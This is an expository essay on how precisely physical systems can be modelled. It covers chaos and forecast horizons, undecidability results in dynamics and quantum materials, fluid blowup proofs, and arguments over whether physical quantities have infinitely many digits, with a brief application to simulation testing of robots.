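# How precisely can physical systems be modelled, and how much confidence can a model of a real environment support?

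## The assumption that a physical model can be made as accurate as we like

A physical model is a set of equations, or a program that solves them, that describes part of the world, such as a planet's orbit, tomorrow's weather or a robot arm reaching for a box. That part of the world is the model's target system. The target's state at any moment is the full list of values, such as positions, speeds and temperatures, that together with the laws determines what the target will do, or at least the probabilities of what it will do. The dynamics is the rule by which the state changes over time. A modeller measures the state, writes down the dynamics and computes forward, and each step introduces some error. Many arguments assume that good enough instruments, theory and computers could make this error as small as we like.

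### Laplace's intellect and its three powers

In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that can analyse all these data at once. It would know the future as well as the past. Laplace was thinking of astronomy, where Clairaut had calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet and predicted that it would next pass the sun in early April 1759. Laplace thought that a single molecule of air follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that the two cases look different only because of our ignorance. But he wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence.

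Later scientists were sometimes bolder. The mathematician John von Neumann believed that powerful computers and clever numerical methods would eventually let us forecast the weather accurately and even control it (Caprara and Vulpiani, 2016, *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics*).

Such a hope requires the three abilities that *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) attributes to Laplace's demon: it knows the true starting state of the target, it knows the true dynamics, and it can compute the result for any starting state and any later time, as fast as it likes. Each can fail separately. A forecaster may have perfect equations but a poor thermometer, perfect data but an equation with a term missing, or perfect data and equations but a calculation that would never end.

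Frigg and colleagues apply the three powers to any chosen part of the world, since nobody models the whole of it. This makes the first power harder to obtain than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* describes a woman who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star has caught her eye. The starlight entered the solar system only a day earlier, so even a complete description of the solar system a month ago would have left out the light that kept her outside.

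### What the assumption claims

To assume that a physical model can be made as accurate as we like is to assume that, for any tolerance and any horizon, some obtainable measurement, set of equations and finite computation will keep the model's error within the tolerance for the whole horizon. The tolerance is the largest prediction error the user accepts, and the horizon is how far ahead the prediction reaches.

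The user first sets the accuracy required, and the modeller then looks for a model that meets it. A stricter demand may therefore call for a better model, and no single model has to satisfy every user. One demand that no model can meet is enough to refute the assumption, but the refutation may matter very little in practice. An engineer who needs predictions accurate to one centimetre over two seconds loses nothing if no model can be accurate to one millimetre over a year.

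Some people who argue about this assumption mean that a model can be exact, and others mean that it can come as close as we like. *Indeterminism, causality and information* (2020) describes a "principle of infinite precision", on which physical quantities have perfectly sharp values, and treats it as a necessary condition for determinism (the thesis that the present state and the laws fix everything that follows). Its example is a particle bouncing back and forth in a closed cavity. If the particle has an exact position but a slightly indefinite speed, the range of places where it might be widens until it fills the cavity. Exact prediction then fails, but prediction can still be as close as we like. The range widens only in proportion to time, so some finite precision is enough for any tolerance and time horizon. If the cavity is a metre long and the speed is uncertain by a millionth of a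 metre per second, the particle could be anywhere after about eleven and a half days. With a speed ten times more precise, this would take ten times as long.

A model that exists in principle may also be impossible for anyone inside the world to obtain. Caprara and Vulpiani criticize the philosopher Karl Popper for defining determinism as the possibility of predicting a closed system's future state, because they think determinism concerns how nature behaves, while predictability concerns what people can work out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction and adds that, in any world remotely like ours, even an infinite intelligence would lack the computing power to predict the actual future if it had to be part of that world.

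Models also differ in what they are meant to predict. A model may be used to predict what one particular system will do (a trajectory prediction) or how often each outcome occurs (a statistical prediction). Some users also do not need the whole state. Even if each molecule of air follows a definite path, as Laplace thought, a driver checking a tyre needs only the pressure, and can get it without following any molecule. An argument that one of these kinds of prediction is possible or impossible may not apply to the others.

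### Chaos and the forecast horizon

The best-known obstacle to predicting trajectories is chaos, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. According to *Causality, determinism and predictability* (Murthy and Usha Devi, 2026), Laplace in effect assumed that a small error at the start stays small. This is true of many systems, but Henri Poincaré's work on three bodies moving under gravity showed that it is false for others, even though each exact starting state still has exactly one future.

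Caprara and Vulpiani explain the mechanism with a rule that can be run by hand. The rule doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole number in front of the point, and repeats. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step discards the first digit after the point. If someone has measured the starting number to twenty binary digits, or about one part in a million, then after twenty steps the result depends entirely on digits that nobody measured. It can't be predicted, even though the rule is known exactly and the arithmetic is easy.

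In a chaotic system a small error grows, on average, as

error(t) = error(0) × e^(t/L)

where L is the Lyapunov time, in which the error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. (Physicists more often quote its inverse, the Lyapunov exponent.) For the doubling rule L is about 1.44 steps. The formula applies only while the error is small compared with the system, since two states can drift no further apart than the system allows. To find the horizon, set the error equal to the tolerance and solve for the time:

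horizon = L × ln(tolerance / error(0))

Because the horizon of a chaotic system depends on the logarithm of the starting error, dividing error(0) by ten adds only L × ln(10), or about 2.3 L, to the horizon, however accurate the measurement already was. For the particle in the cavity, the same improvement multiplied the horizon by ten.

The solar system, Laplace's own model of predictability, is a good example. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar reported in *A numerical experiment on the chaotic behaviour of the Solar System* that the planets' motion is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. Suppose the tolerance is 1.5 million kilometres, one hundredth of the Earth's distance from the sun, and astronomers know the Earth's position to 15 metres. The ratio is a hundred million, and its natural logarithm is 18.4, so the horizon is 18.4 Lyapunov times, or 92 million years.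 Knowing the position to 1.5 metres would extend the horizon to about 104 million years, and to 15 centimetres, about 115 million. Even knowing it to the width of an atom would extend the horizon only to about 220 million years.

Such figures are sensitive to L. *Marginal stability and chaos in the solar system* gives an error of 150 million kilometres after 100 million years, from the same initial error of 15 metres. That is tenfold growth every 10 million years, or an L of 4.3 million years. With L at exactly 5 million years, the formula gives only about 7 million kilometres.

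A more serious problem was that the early calculations had left out some bodies. Laskar, Gastineau and colleagues (2011), in *Strong chaos induced by close encounters with Ceres and Vesta*, added the main asteroids and found that close encounters make the motion of Ceres and Vesta unpredictable over 400,000 years, however well space missions measure them. After that, nobody can calculate their pull on the planets. As a result, they conclude, nobody will ever recover the precise history of the Earth's eccentricity (how far its orbit departs from a circle) beyond 60 million years. The Observatoire de Paris notes that even knowing the asteroids' positions to 1.5 millimetres would not extend this limit. Laskar (2011) said in a lecture that past 60 million years, a tenfold gain in precision adds only 50,000 years, where one might have hoped for 10 million. The accuracy of the horizon formula therefore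 depends on which bodies the model includes, and omitting these two small ones had made the earlier horizon far too long.

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing among three round disks on an idealised, frictionless table. Two balls on parallel paths very close together strike a disk at slightly different points on its curve, so they leave at slightly different angles and drift apart. If the disks have a radius of 2 centimetres and are 5 centimetres apart, the gap between the balls grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the size of an atom becomes 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, which is enough to turn a direct hit into a miss. To predict twenty-four bounces, a player would have to place the ball to within a distance thousands of times smaller than a proton. Quantum mechanics rules out anything close to that precision, so even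 an "arbitrarily precise simulation" of the table would not help.

The pinball case also shows that chaos alone defeats the assumption in practice but not in principle, at least in classical mechanics. For any tolerance and horizon, a starting error of tolerance × e^(−horizon/L) is small enough, but people can't always measure the starting state that precisely. Heninger observes that good players hardly notice the chaos, because they catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps where its path is easy to foresee.

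### Ensembles and statistical prediction

A forecaster who does not know the exact starting state can run the model many times from slightly different starting states, all compatible with the measurements. This set of runs is called an ensemble. If 300 of 1,000 runs end in rain, the forecast is a 30 per cent chance of rain. Frigg and colleagues imagine an apprentice of Laplace's demon who has the true dynamics and unlimited computing power but only imprecise observations. Chaos makes her single forecasts unreliable, but her ensemble still gives probabilities as informative as her observations allow.

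Those probabilities do lose their detail with time. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, distinguishes two kinds of unpredictability. In the milder kind, the runs have spread out further than the accuracy the user wants. In the more severe kind, knowing the starting state no longer changes the probability of any outcome of interest, for practical purposes. After the first sets in but before the second, an ensemble can provide information that long-run averages cannot. After that, only the averages are left, though they may still be useful. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit of detailed weather forecasts at about ten days and points to historical records for anything later. Similarly, nobody can say where the Earth will be on its orbit in a billion years, but Laskar has put the chance of a collision among the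 four inner planets over the next five billion years at 1 per cent, as the Observatoire de Paris reports.

All of this depends on the equations being right. The runs of an ensemble start from different states but use the same equations, so an error in the equations affects every run.

### From "we can refine it" to "we can ignore the rest"

The assumption matters mostly because people infer from it that they can neglect a model's remaining error, or at least bound it. Frigg and colleagues use the term "closeness-to-goodness link" for a closely related idea, that a model close enough to the truth will give predictions close enough to what happens. They use a simulated fish pond to argue that this does not hold in general for nonlinear models.

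Even if the assumption were true, neglecting a model's error would need more support than it usually gets. We cannot infer how wrong the present model is from the fact that a better one exists. A small error in the equations can also produce a large error in the forecast, depending on the dynamics and the horizon. Neglecting the error is sometimes justified. If the equations are right, the Lyapunov time is known and the horizon is short, the formula above gives a usable estimate of how large the error can get. The justification then comes from that estimate rather than from the general idea that models can improve.

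People who test machines in simulation regularly rely on this assumption. Suppose a warehouse robot gets through 100,000 simulated shifts without hitting anyone, and its maker wants to conclude that it will rarely hit anyone in a real warehouse. The maker needs only a statistical prediction of one quantity over one shift at a time, which is much less than Laplace's intellect could predict. Chaos may be a lesser worry here, because the robot checks its surroundings many times a second and corrects itself before small errors can build up. (AI Impacts makes a similar point about weather, which people could steer to some extent if they adjusted their inputs daily.) The greater worry is what the simulator gets wrong or leaves out, such as a wet patch on the floor, a worn wheel, or the way people step out from behind shelves. Any of these could produce a false clearance, in which the robot passes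 a test in simulation that it would fail in reality. If refining the simulator could always remove or bound such differences, the maker could gain confidence by improving it. Otherwise some of the confidence has to come from elsewhere, most obviously from trials of the real machine.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether refinement can make a physical model as accurate as we like. A mathematical proof can show that no computation answers a certain question, even given the exact laws and the exact starting state. Such a proof is final, but it applies to an idealised system, which a real warehouse or atmosphere may not resemble. Physical theory bears on whether quantities have exact values and how far the known laws hold, and its conclusions are as secure as the theory itself. Numerical experiments can measure how much further ahead a model can predict with each gain in precision, including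 in turbulent fluids, where the prediction horizon may stay finite however small the starting error. However, they compare one model with another, so they cannot reveal what both leave out. Philosophical argument can test what a model's past successes justify believing about a system open to outside influences. The record of models in use is the only evidence here that compares predictions with what happened, and it covers only conditions that people have already met.

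## Mathematical proofs about what can be computed from known laws

Even when a modeller knows a system's exact dynamics and exact starting state, whether a computer can predict its behaviour depends mostly on the question. A program can usually calculate where a system will be at noon, to three decimal places. For some systems, though, no program can determine whether a particular event will ever happen.

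### Computing a future state to any tolerance

In *Quantum theory, the Church–Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), the physicist David Deutsch proposed, as a principle of physics rather than a theorem, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A universal computer can run any program, as a laptop could if it never ran out of memory. Deutsch noted that classical physics violates the principle, taken literally, because a classical particle can be anywhere in a continuous range of positions and an ordinary computer does not have enough distinct states to match them all. He argued that quantum physics does obey the principle, with a quantum computer as the simulator.

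An ordinary computer has to approximate continuous quantities. In 1912 Émile Borel called a number computable if, for any whole number n, someone can obtain a fraction that differs from it by at most 1/n. Papayannopoulos, in *Unrealistic Models for Realistic Computations*, describes the modern version for functions. The user chooses an allowed error, the program looks up as many digits of the input as it needs, and after finitely many steps it writes an output within that error. This is very close to assuming that a model can be made as accurate as we like, but with measurement replaced by a look-up that never fails. Papayannopoulos compares this approach with a rival theory in which a machine adds or compares two exact real numbers in a single step. Different problems count as solvable under the two theories. No real machine can handle exact real numbers, since writing out π in full would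 take forever, so the results below use the approximating theory.

Most physical laws are differential equations, which give the rate at which the state is changing. The simplest way to solve one is Euler's method: work out the current rate of change, move the state along at that rate for a short time h, and repeat. Over a horizon T, the error is at most

error ≤ (h × M / 2K) × (e^(K×T) − 1)

where K limits how strongly the rate of change responds to the state, and M limits how quickly the rate itself changes along the way. If K and M exist, a small enough h meets any tolerance, provided the computer carries enough digits. With K and M both equal to 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, a horizon of 10 takes about 11 million steps, and a horizon of 20 takes about 490 billion. Better methods need far fewer.

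Chaos does not prevent such computation. The doubling rule from the previous section uses up one binary digit of the starting number per step, but a program with access to the exact number can read more digits.

The limit K matters. In 1979 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards constructed a differential equation that has no such limit. A program can evaluate the equation to any accuracy, but it has no computable solution. Even with a K, solving an equation can take a very long time. Akitoshi Kawamura proved in *Lipschitz continuous ordinary differential equations are polynomial-space complete* (2010) that some of these equations are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. If such problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe, the number of steps needed grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits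 wanted. Kawamura's equations are artificial, however. If a convergent power series gives the law, as it does for gravity between bodies that do not collide, the number of steps needed to model a fixed period grows only as a power of the number of digits.

### The halting problem and an uncomputable wave

Nearly all the negative results start from the fact that no program can tell in every case whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Tachikawa (2022), in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*, gives the standard proof. Suppose there were a perfect checker that takes any program and its input and reports correctly whether the program will stop. A programmer could then use it to write a contrary program, which takes a program's text, checks whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When run on its own text, the contrary program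 would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot exist. Mathematicians call a family of yes-or-no questions undecidable if, as here, no single program answers all of them correctly.

In 1981 Pour-El and Richards used this fact to construct a starting wave whose height a program can compute everywhere, to any accuracy, but which evolves under the ordinary wave equation, which describes sound, into a wave whose height no program can compute. Their construction relies on John Myhill's 1971 theorem that a curve can have computable heights but uncomputable slopes. Such a curve can be built by numbering all programs and adding a ripple for each program n that stops, with a slope of 2^(−n) but a height of only 2^(−n−s), where s is the number of steps the program takes. Running the programs for k steps each gives the height of the curve to within 2^(−k),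 because any that stop later add less than 2^(−k) between them. The slope where the ripples meet depends on which programs ever stop, however late, so anyone who could compute it could solve the halting problem. When a spherical wave closes in on its centre, the height there depends on the slope of the starting wave, so the uncomputable slope becomes an uncomputable height.

The standard reply is that height at a mathematical point is the wrong thing to measure. A ripple from a program that stops after s steps is only about 2^(−s) wide, so it disturbs a tiny region around the centre and carries almost no energy. Pour-El and Richards themselves showed that the wave is computable if the error is measured as the energy of the difference between the computed wave and the true one. Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed in *Is wave propagation computable or can wave computers beat the Turing machine?*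 (2002) that the problem also disappears if the program has the starting slopes as well as the heights. A microphone averages over its width, so it could never pick up the uncomputable part. The reply seems right for any real wave. It also means that "as accurate as we like" has no definite meaning until someone chooses how to measure the error.

### A particle that runs a program

*Unpredictability and undecidability in dynamical systems* (1990), by the physicist Cristopher Moore, describes a single particle whose motion carries out the steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time, changes it if the program requires, and moves one cell left or right. The head also has a finite number of internal settings that determine what it does next.

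Moore's construction turns the whole tape into the position of a point in a square. The digits from the cell under the head rightwards, written after a binary point, form a number y between 0 and 1. The digits to the left of the head, read outwards, form another such number x. Checking whether y is below one half shows which digit the current cell holds. When the head moves right, y doubles and drops its whole-number part, as in the doubling rule, and the dropped digit moves to the front of x, which halves to make room. When the head moves left, the reverse happens. With one square for each internal setting, every step of the computer amounts to cutting the squares into a few rectangles, stretching them in one direction, squeezing them in the other and moving them to new places.

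Moore then showed that a particle moving under suitable forces in three dimensions can do the same thing. The particle repeatedly crosses a surface, and this cutting and stretching takes each crossing point to the next. One region of the surface corresponds to the computer having stopped. A program that could tell, for every starting point, whether the particle will ever enter that region would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. In *Physical Unknowables*, Svozil gives the general argument that the halting problem applies to any deterministic system that can contain a universal computer, even though each of the system's steps is computable.

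Unlike chaos, this obstacle remains even when the starting state is known exactly. However, only questions about unlimited time are undecidable. Running the computer for a million steps shows where the particle will make its millionth crossing. The particle's position must also be infinitely precise. If the surface is a metre wide and the computer uses just 100 cells on each side of the head, the position has to be accurate to about 8 × 10^(−31) metres, which is over a million billion times smaller than a proton.

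### Infinite materials and fluids that compute

The best-known undecidable question in physics is whether a material has a spectral gap, which is the energy needed to lift it from its lowest energy level to the next. Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no program can always determine whether a material has a gap from the forces between neighbouring particles on a flat grid. They designed forces for which the lowest-energy state records a computation, and the existence of a gap depends on whether that computation stops. Tachikawa recounts that Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and two colleagues later extended the proof to a single line of particles. Tachikawa adds that such results usually come with one particular system for which the property can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

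The theorem is about an infinite grid, and critics have objected that a computer can in principle calculate the gap of any finite sample. Tachikawa replies that the calculation is exponentially hard. Describing 300 particles with two states each takes about 2 × 10^90 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The reply is fair, but it shows that the calculation is impractical rather than undecidable. I think Cubitt and colleagues themselves drew a more useful warning.

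Physicists often calculate the gap for small samples and extrapolate to large ones. For the materials in the proof, samples can behave one way up to some size and the opposite way beyond it, and no general formula gives that size.

In theory, fluids can compute too. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady flow of a frictionless fluid in which the path of a drifting speck carries out the steps of a universal computer, so no program can always determine whether a speck will reach a given region. Their fluid fills a curved space whose geometry they chose for the purpose. Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas later found such a flow in ordinary flat space, but it has infinite energy. In *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025), Søren Dyhr, Ángel González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas showed that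 friction does not rule out such flows, again in specially shaped spaces. In all these cases the flow never changes, so its speed at every point is easy to predict. The limit on prediction applies to where a speck ends up after unlimited time, and the speck's starting position has to encode the computer's input with perfect accuracy.

### What a little noise does

Real systems do not keep perfect accuracy, because they are always being disturbed. Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas studied the effect of such noise in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012). They considered what fraction of its time, in the long run, a system with a few variables spends in each part of a bounded region that it never leaves. For some simple systems without noise, no program can compute these fractions. They proved that a program generally can if each step also includes a small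 random disturbance. For common kinds of noise the computation is efficient, with work that grows only as a power of the number of digits wanted.

Noise helps because it destroys fine detail. Suppose Moore's particle receives a random kick of about a millionth of the width of the square at every step. Two positions closer together than that soon become impossible to tell apart, so the square effectively has about 10^12 distinguishable cells. The particle can then carry about 40 binary digits of information from one step to the next, whereas Moore's construction required infinitely many. A program can list the cells, calculate the probability of moving from any cell to any other, and solve for the long-run fraction of time the particle spends in each. Braverman, Rojas and Jonathan Schneider (2015) generalised this into the thesis that the memory of a physical system limits how hard its long-run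 behaviour can be to compute.

The same kicks make trajectories harder to predict, so noise helps only with statistical prediction. The result also requires a system of limited size. With 1,000 variables instead of two, each blurred to one part in a million, the state space would have 10^6000 cells, making the calculation impractical, though still possible in principle. In an infinite system, noise need not prevent computation. Péter Gács proved that an infinite row of simple computing cells can keep correcting its own errors and so compute reliably forever. For a bounded system with few variables and known noise, however, undecidability is not a good reason to doubt a long-run average.

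### Whether a model can outrun its target

A forecast is useful only if it is ready before the event. Some systems have a shortcut for finding a later state without calculating the steps in between. Under the doubling rule, for example, the state after a million steps is the starting number without its first million binary digits. In 1985 the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no such shortcut, so the only way to find their state after n steps is to calculate all n. He called this computational irreducibility.

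His favourite examples were cellular automata, rows of cells that each update according to their own value and their neighbours' values. One of these, Rule 110, can run any program if the row is infinitely long (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025, *What does it mean for a system to compute?*). Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, tried to make the conjecture precise and found that the obvious definition, which requires any predicting program to pass through the system's own states, is too strict. A program could avoid those states by computing a slightly altered version of each one and correcting the last, but this would not be a shortcut. They also point out that the idea makes sense only for a family of predictions, because the fastest program for any single answer just prints it.

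Some limits on computational shortcuts have been proved. Zwirn and Delahaye show that no program can speed up a universal computer by much more than the square of a logarithm, which is a small factor even for very long runs. This limit is on the number of steps rather than the time they take, so a fast computer can still finish before the slow system it is predicting. The limit applies to predicting every detail, and less detailed predictions can be easier. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found in 2004 that some irreducible automata, including one that can run any program, follow simpler rules when blocks of cells are treated as single cells. Much practical modelling depends on this kind of simplification, such as describing the air in a tyre by its pressure instead of tracking each molecule.

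### Predictors that are part of the world

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) examines predictors that are part of the world they predict, unlike Laplace's intellect, which stood outside it. Wolpert defines an inference device as a pair of functions of the whole history of the universe. One function gives how the device is set up, including the question it is asked, and the other gives its yes-or-no answer. The device can infer a feature of the world if, for each possible value of that feature, some set-up guarantees a correct answer about whether the feature has that value. This standard is generous because it also counts answers that are right by accident.

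Wolpert proves that no device can infer everything. Suppose that at ten o'clock someone asks a forecaster a yes-or-no question, which she must answer at eleven. Each state the world could be in at eleven if she is then answering yes leads to some state at noon. Let the question be whether the world at noon will be outside this set of noon states. If she answers yes, it will be inside the set, and if she answers no, it will be outside, so she is wrong either way. The argument does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or infinite detail, and it holds even if she has unlimited computing power. The same is true of a team of forecasters with a supervisor who chooses among them, because the whole team is one device. Wolpert also proves that two predictors cannot both reliably predict each other if each can be set up independently of the other.

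The theorem refutes Laplace only if his intellect has to be part of the universe and answer every question about it. The question the forecaster cannot answer correctly is indirectly about her own answer, and a second forecaster may be able to answer it. Wolpert also rejects the stronger claim that a prediction can never account for the effect of people learning about it, since engineers design control systems that routinely do this. An astronomer's prediction of Saturn's position does not affect Saturn, and the theorem does not limit its accuracy. The theorem matters more for predictions that can change the outcome, such as a traffic forecast that drivers read before they choose a route.

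### Infinite speeds in the equations of fluid flow

The guarantee for differential equations covers only the period in which the solution stays finite and well behaved, which can be short. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square, it equals 1/(1 − t) at time t and becomes infinite at t = 1, which mathematicians call a blowup. Daniel Graça, Ning Zhong and Jorge Buescu proved in 2009 that no program can determine in general whether the solution of a differential equation will blow up.

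Until 2026 nobody knew whether this could happen in the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers and forecasters use for air, water and blood. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. The term (u·∇)u, by which the flow carries itself along, can concentrate motion into smaller and smaller regions, while viscosity smooths it out. Conservation of energy does not settle which of them wins. If a region halves in width in every direction while its speed doubles, its energy falls by half. Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, had already found a blowup in a modified equation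 that obeys the same energy law.

In September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a proof that the real equations can blow up as well. In the proof, a smooth outside force sets a fluid at rest moving. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, and its core shrinks and speeds up until its speed grows without bound within a finite time. The total energy stays finite. The force stays smooth because the enormous terms in the equation almost exactly cancel. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a computer check of the proof in the language Lean gave mathematicians confidence in it.

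That left open whether a fluid could do this without an outside force. In November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that it can, and they too provided a Lean version. With Matei Coiculescu they proved the same for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) outlines the strategy for Navier–Stokes. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument about small errors then shows that an exact solution lies nearby. *Universality and possible blowup in fluid equations* (Tao, 2021) had discussed a more speculative route, which would have used the ability of fluids to act as computers.

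No real fluid reaches infinite speed. The equations treat a fluid as continuous and incompressible, and a blowup violates both assumptions well before the speed becomes infinite. Engineers usually stop treating air as incompressible at about 100 metres per second, and a continuous description of air at sea level fails at scales near 70 nanometres, the typical distance a molecule travels between collisions. The proofs therefore show that a smooth flow can develop under the equations into one that no longer describes a real fluid. They also rule out a theorem that every flow that starts smooth stays smooth, which would have let a modeller rely on a fine enough grid without checking the particular case.

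Much less has changed for ordinary flows. Both proofs show that at least one blowup exists, but neither shows how common blowups are or whether anything like them could arise in a pipe or over a wing. For *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac asked several specialists about the September proof. Florian Schaefer of New York University pointed out that engineers already treat the equations as an approximation with a limited range of validity. Justin Beroz, who runs a turbulence engineering company, expected little effect on engineering and complained instead that airflow simulation software is not good enough. A new aeroplane can take ten years and 30 billion dollars to develop, and he estimated that about half of both goes on physical prototypes and wind tunnels as a result.

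## Physical theory on exact quantities and known laws

The proofs about computation assume an exact law, and many also assume an exact starting state. Both have to come from physics. But a quantity such as a marble's position may have no exact value for measurements to approach, and the laws physicists use today may be wrong or incomplete in ways that matter to a modeller.

### Do physical quantities have infinitely many digits?

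Classical mechanics describes the position of a marble's centre with three real numbers, each with infinitely many decimal digits. In *Indeterminism in Physics, Classical Chaos and Bohmian Mechanics*, Gisin (2019) argues that most of those digits describe nothing physical.

Gisin starts from the premise that a finite volume of space can hold only a finite amount of information, because each bit (a 0 or 1) has to be stored in something physical, which takes up room. A typical real number contains an infinite amount of information. Computable numbers such as π are exceptions, because a short program can specify them. But there are vastly more real numbers than programs, so the digits of a number picked at random almost certainly can't be generated by any program. (Émile Borel noticed that the digits of one real number could contain the answers to all the yes-or-no questions that people can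 ask in any language.) Gisin concludes that, since the marble fits inside a cubic centimetre, the position of its centre cannot have infinitely many definite digits.

This makes a large difference to a chaotic system but none to a clock or a single planet circling its star, where a little vagueness in the starting state does little harm. Under the doubling rule from the first section, the hundredth binary digit of the starting number decides whether the system is in the left or the right half of its range after 99 steps. If only the first fifty digits have values at the start, the starting state does not determine where the system will be by then. Gisin keeps Newton's equations and changes only the numbers that go into them. *Physics without Determinism* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2019) works out a version in which a digit without a value has a propensity, a number between 0 and 1 that gives its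 tendency to become 1, and later acquires a value at random. Classical physics then need not be deterministic, although its equations are.

Del Santo's *Indeterminism, causality and information* divides the principle of infinite precision into the claim that every quantity has an actual value with all its digits and the claim that people can find out any number of those digits, though never all of them. A model of arbitrary accuracy requires the second claim but not the first. Either could be true without the other. The digits might all exist but be out of reach. Or, as van der Lugt (2020) suggests in *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics*, a quantity might acquire further digits between one measurement and the next, or because of the measurement. People could then keep finding digits forever without infinitely many existing at once. Centuries of improving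 instruments are therefore weak evidence for exact values. Better instruments would also do little to help forecast next month's weather if the digits that determine it do not exist yet.

### Objections to the finite-information argument

Kwok (2020), in *Should Classical Physics Be Interpreted Indeterministically?*, objects that Gisin and Del Santo confuse a length with the number that represents it. A pencil's length is the same whether it is measured in centimetres or inches, although the number differs, and determinism requires only the length to be definite. The objection is fair for a single length, since anyone can choose a unit in which the pencil is exactly 1 long. But the ratio of the pencil's length to its box's length is the same number in every unit, and in classical mechanics that number almost always has digits that continue forever without a pattern. Kwok leaves open whether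 a quantity, apart from any number, contains infinite information.

The premise that a finite volume holds finite information is more vulnerable. Its best-known support is a limit that the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived in 1981 while studying black holes. Storing information takes energy, and too much energy in too small a space collapses into a black hole. The Bekenstein bound is

bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

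where R is the radius of a sphere around the system, E is the system's total energy, including the energy equivalent of its mass, c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a glass marble one centimetre across, weighing 1.3 grams, the limit is about 1.7 × 10^38 bits.

The bound depends on Planck's constant, which appears in quantum theory but not in classical mechanics, and it goes to infinity as ħ goes to zero. So it can't show that classical mechanics is at fault on its own terms. In *Time Really Passes, Science Can't Deny That*, Gisin (2016) concedes that both classical and quantum theory allow infinitely many bits in a finite volume, and asks why anyone should believe them. His argument works better as a claim about the real world, where classical mechanics is only an approximation.

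Even there, the bound may not support Gisin's argument. It limits entropy, and van der Lugt points out that entropy is not the same as the amount of information in a system's exact state. To calculate the entropy of a gas, for example, physicists first divide its possible states into small compartments, which discards the far digits before they count the states. Gisin's simpler point, that every stored bit takes up space, is about information that people write down and read back. It doesn't follow that the information in a marble's exact position takes up space in the same way.

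The bound is also very high. The marble contains about 4 × 10^22 atoms, each with three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. Divided equally among these numbers, 1.7 × 10^38 bits would give each about 700 trillion binary digits, far more than any instrument will measure.

No experiment can decide between the two versions of classical mechanics. Checking whether a far digit has a value requires measuring it, and both versions agree that a measured digit has a value. Gisin accepts that they make the same predictions. He compares the endless digits to the exact particle positions in Bohmian mechanics, a version of quantum theory that restores determinism by adding positions nobody can fully know. Most physicists reject those positions as unnecessary but accept the digits without question. In *Indeterminism in Physics and Intuitionistic Mathematics*, Gisin (2020) makes the more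 modest claim that physics is compatible with indeterminism, which seems right. This does not reduce how far ahead anyone can forecast, because a forecaster would give the same probabilities under either version. But it does mean that the success of classical mechanics is not evidence for an exact state that measurements could approach.

### What the uncertainty principle limits

Quantum theory contains a limit of its own, which experiments do support. In its usual form, the uncertainty principle is

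Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2

Suppose a physicist prepares many particles in the same way, then measures the position of some and the momentum (mass times velocity) of others along the same direction. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, no preparation can make the spread of the positions and the spread of the momenta both arbitrarily small, though either can be if the other is large enough. Better instruments don't remove this limit, because it concerns the states a particle can be in. The principle doesn't limit how precisely a fixed property, such as the electron's mass, can be measured.

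Classical mechanics represents a state by a point, while quantum theory represents it by something more like a cell with a minimum size. *Indeterminism, causality and information* notes that this minimum is Planck's constant for position and momentum along one direction. A silicon atom somewhere in the marble at room temperature could be in any of about 400 million such cells, so identifying its cell takes about 29 binary digits, shared between position and momentum. The quantum limit therefore restricts precision long before the Bekenstein bound does.

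The uncertainty principle hardly matters for large objects. If someone knows the marble's position to within the width of an atom, the principle leaves its speed uncertain by at least 4 × 10^(−22) metres per second. Over a year, that adds about 10^(−14) metres to the uncertainty in its position, a ten-thousandth of an atom's width.

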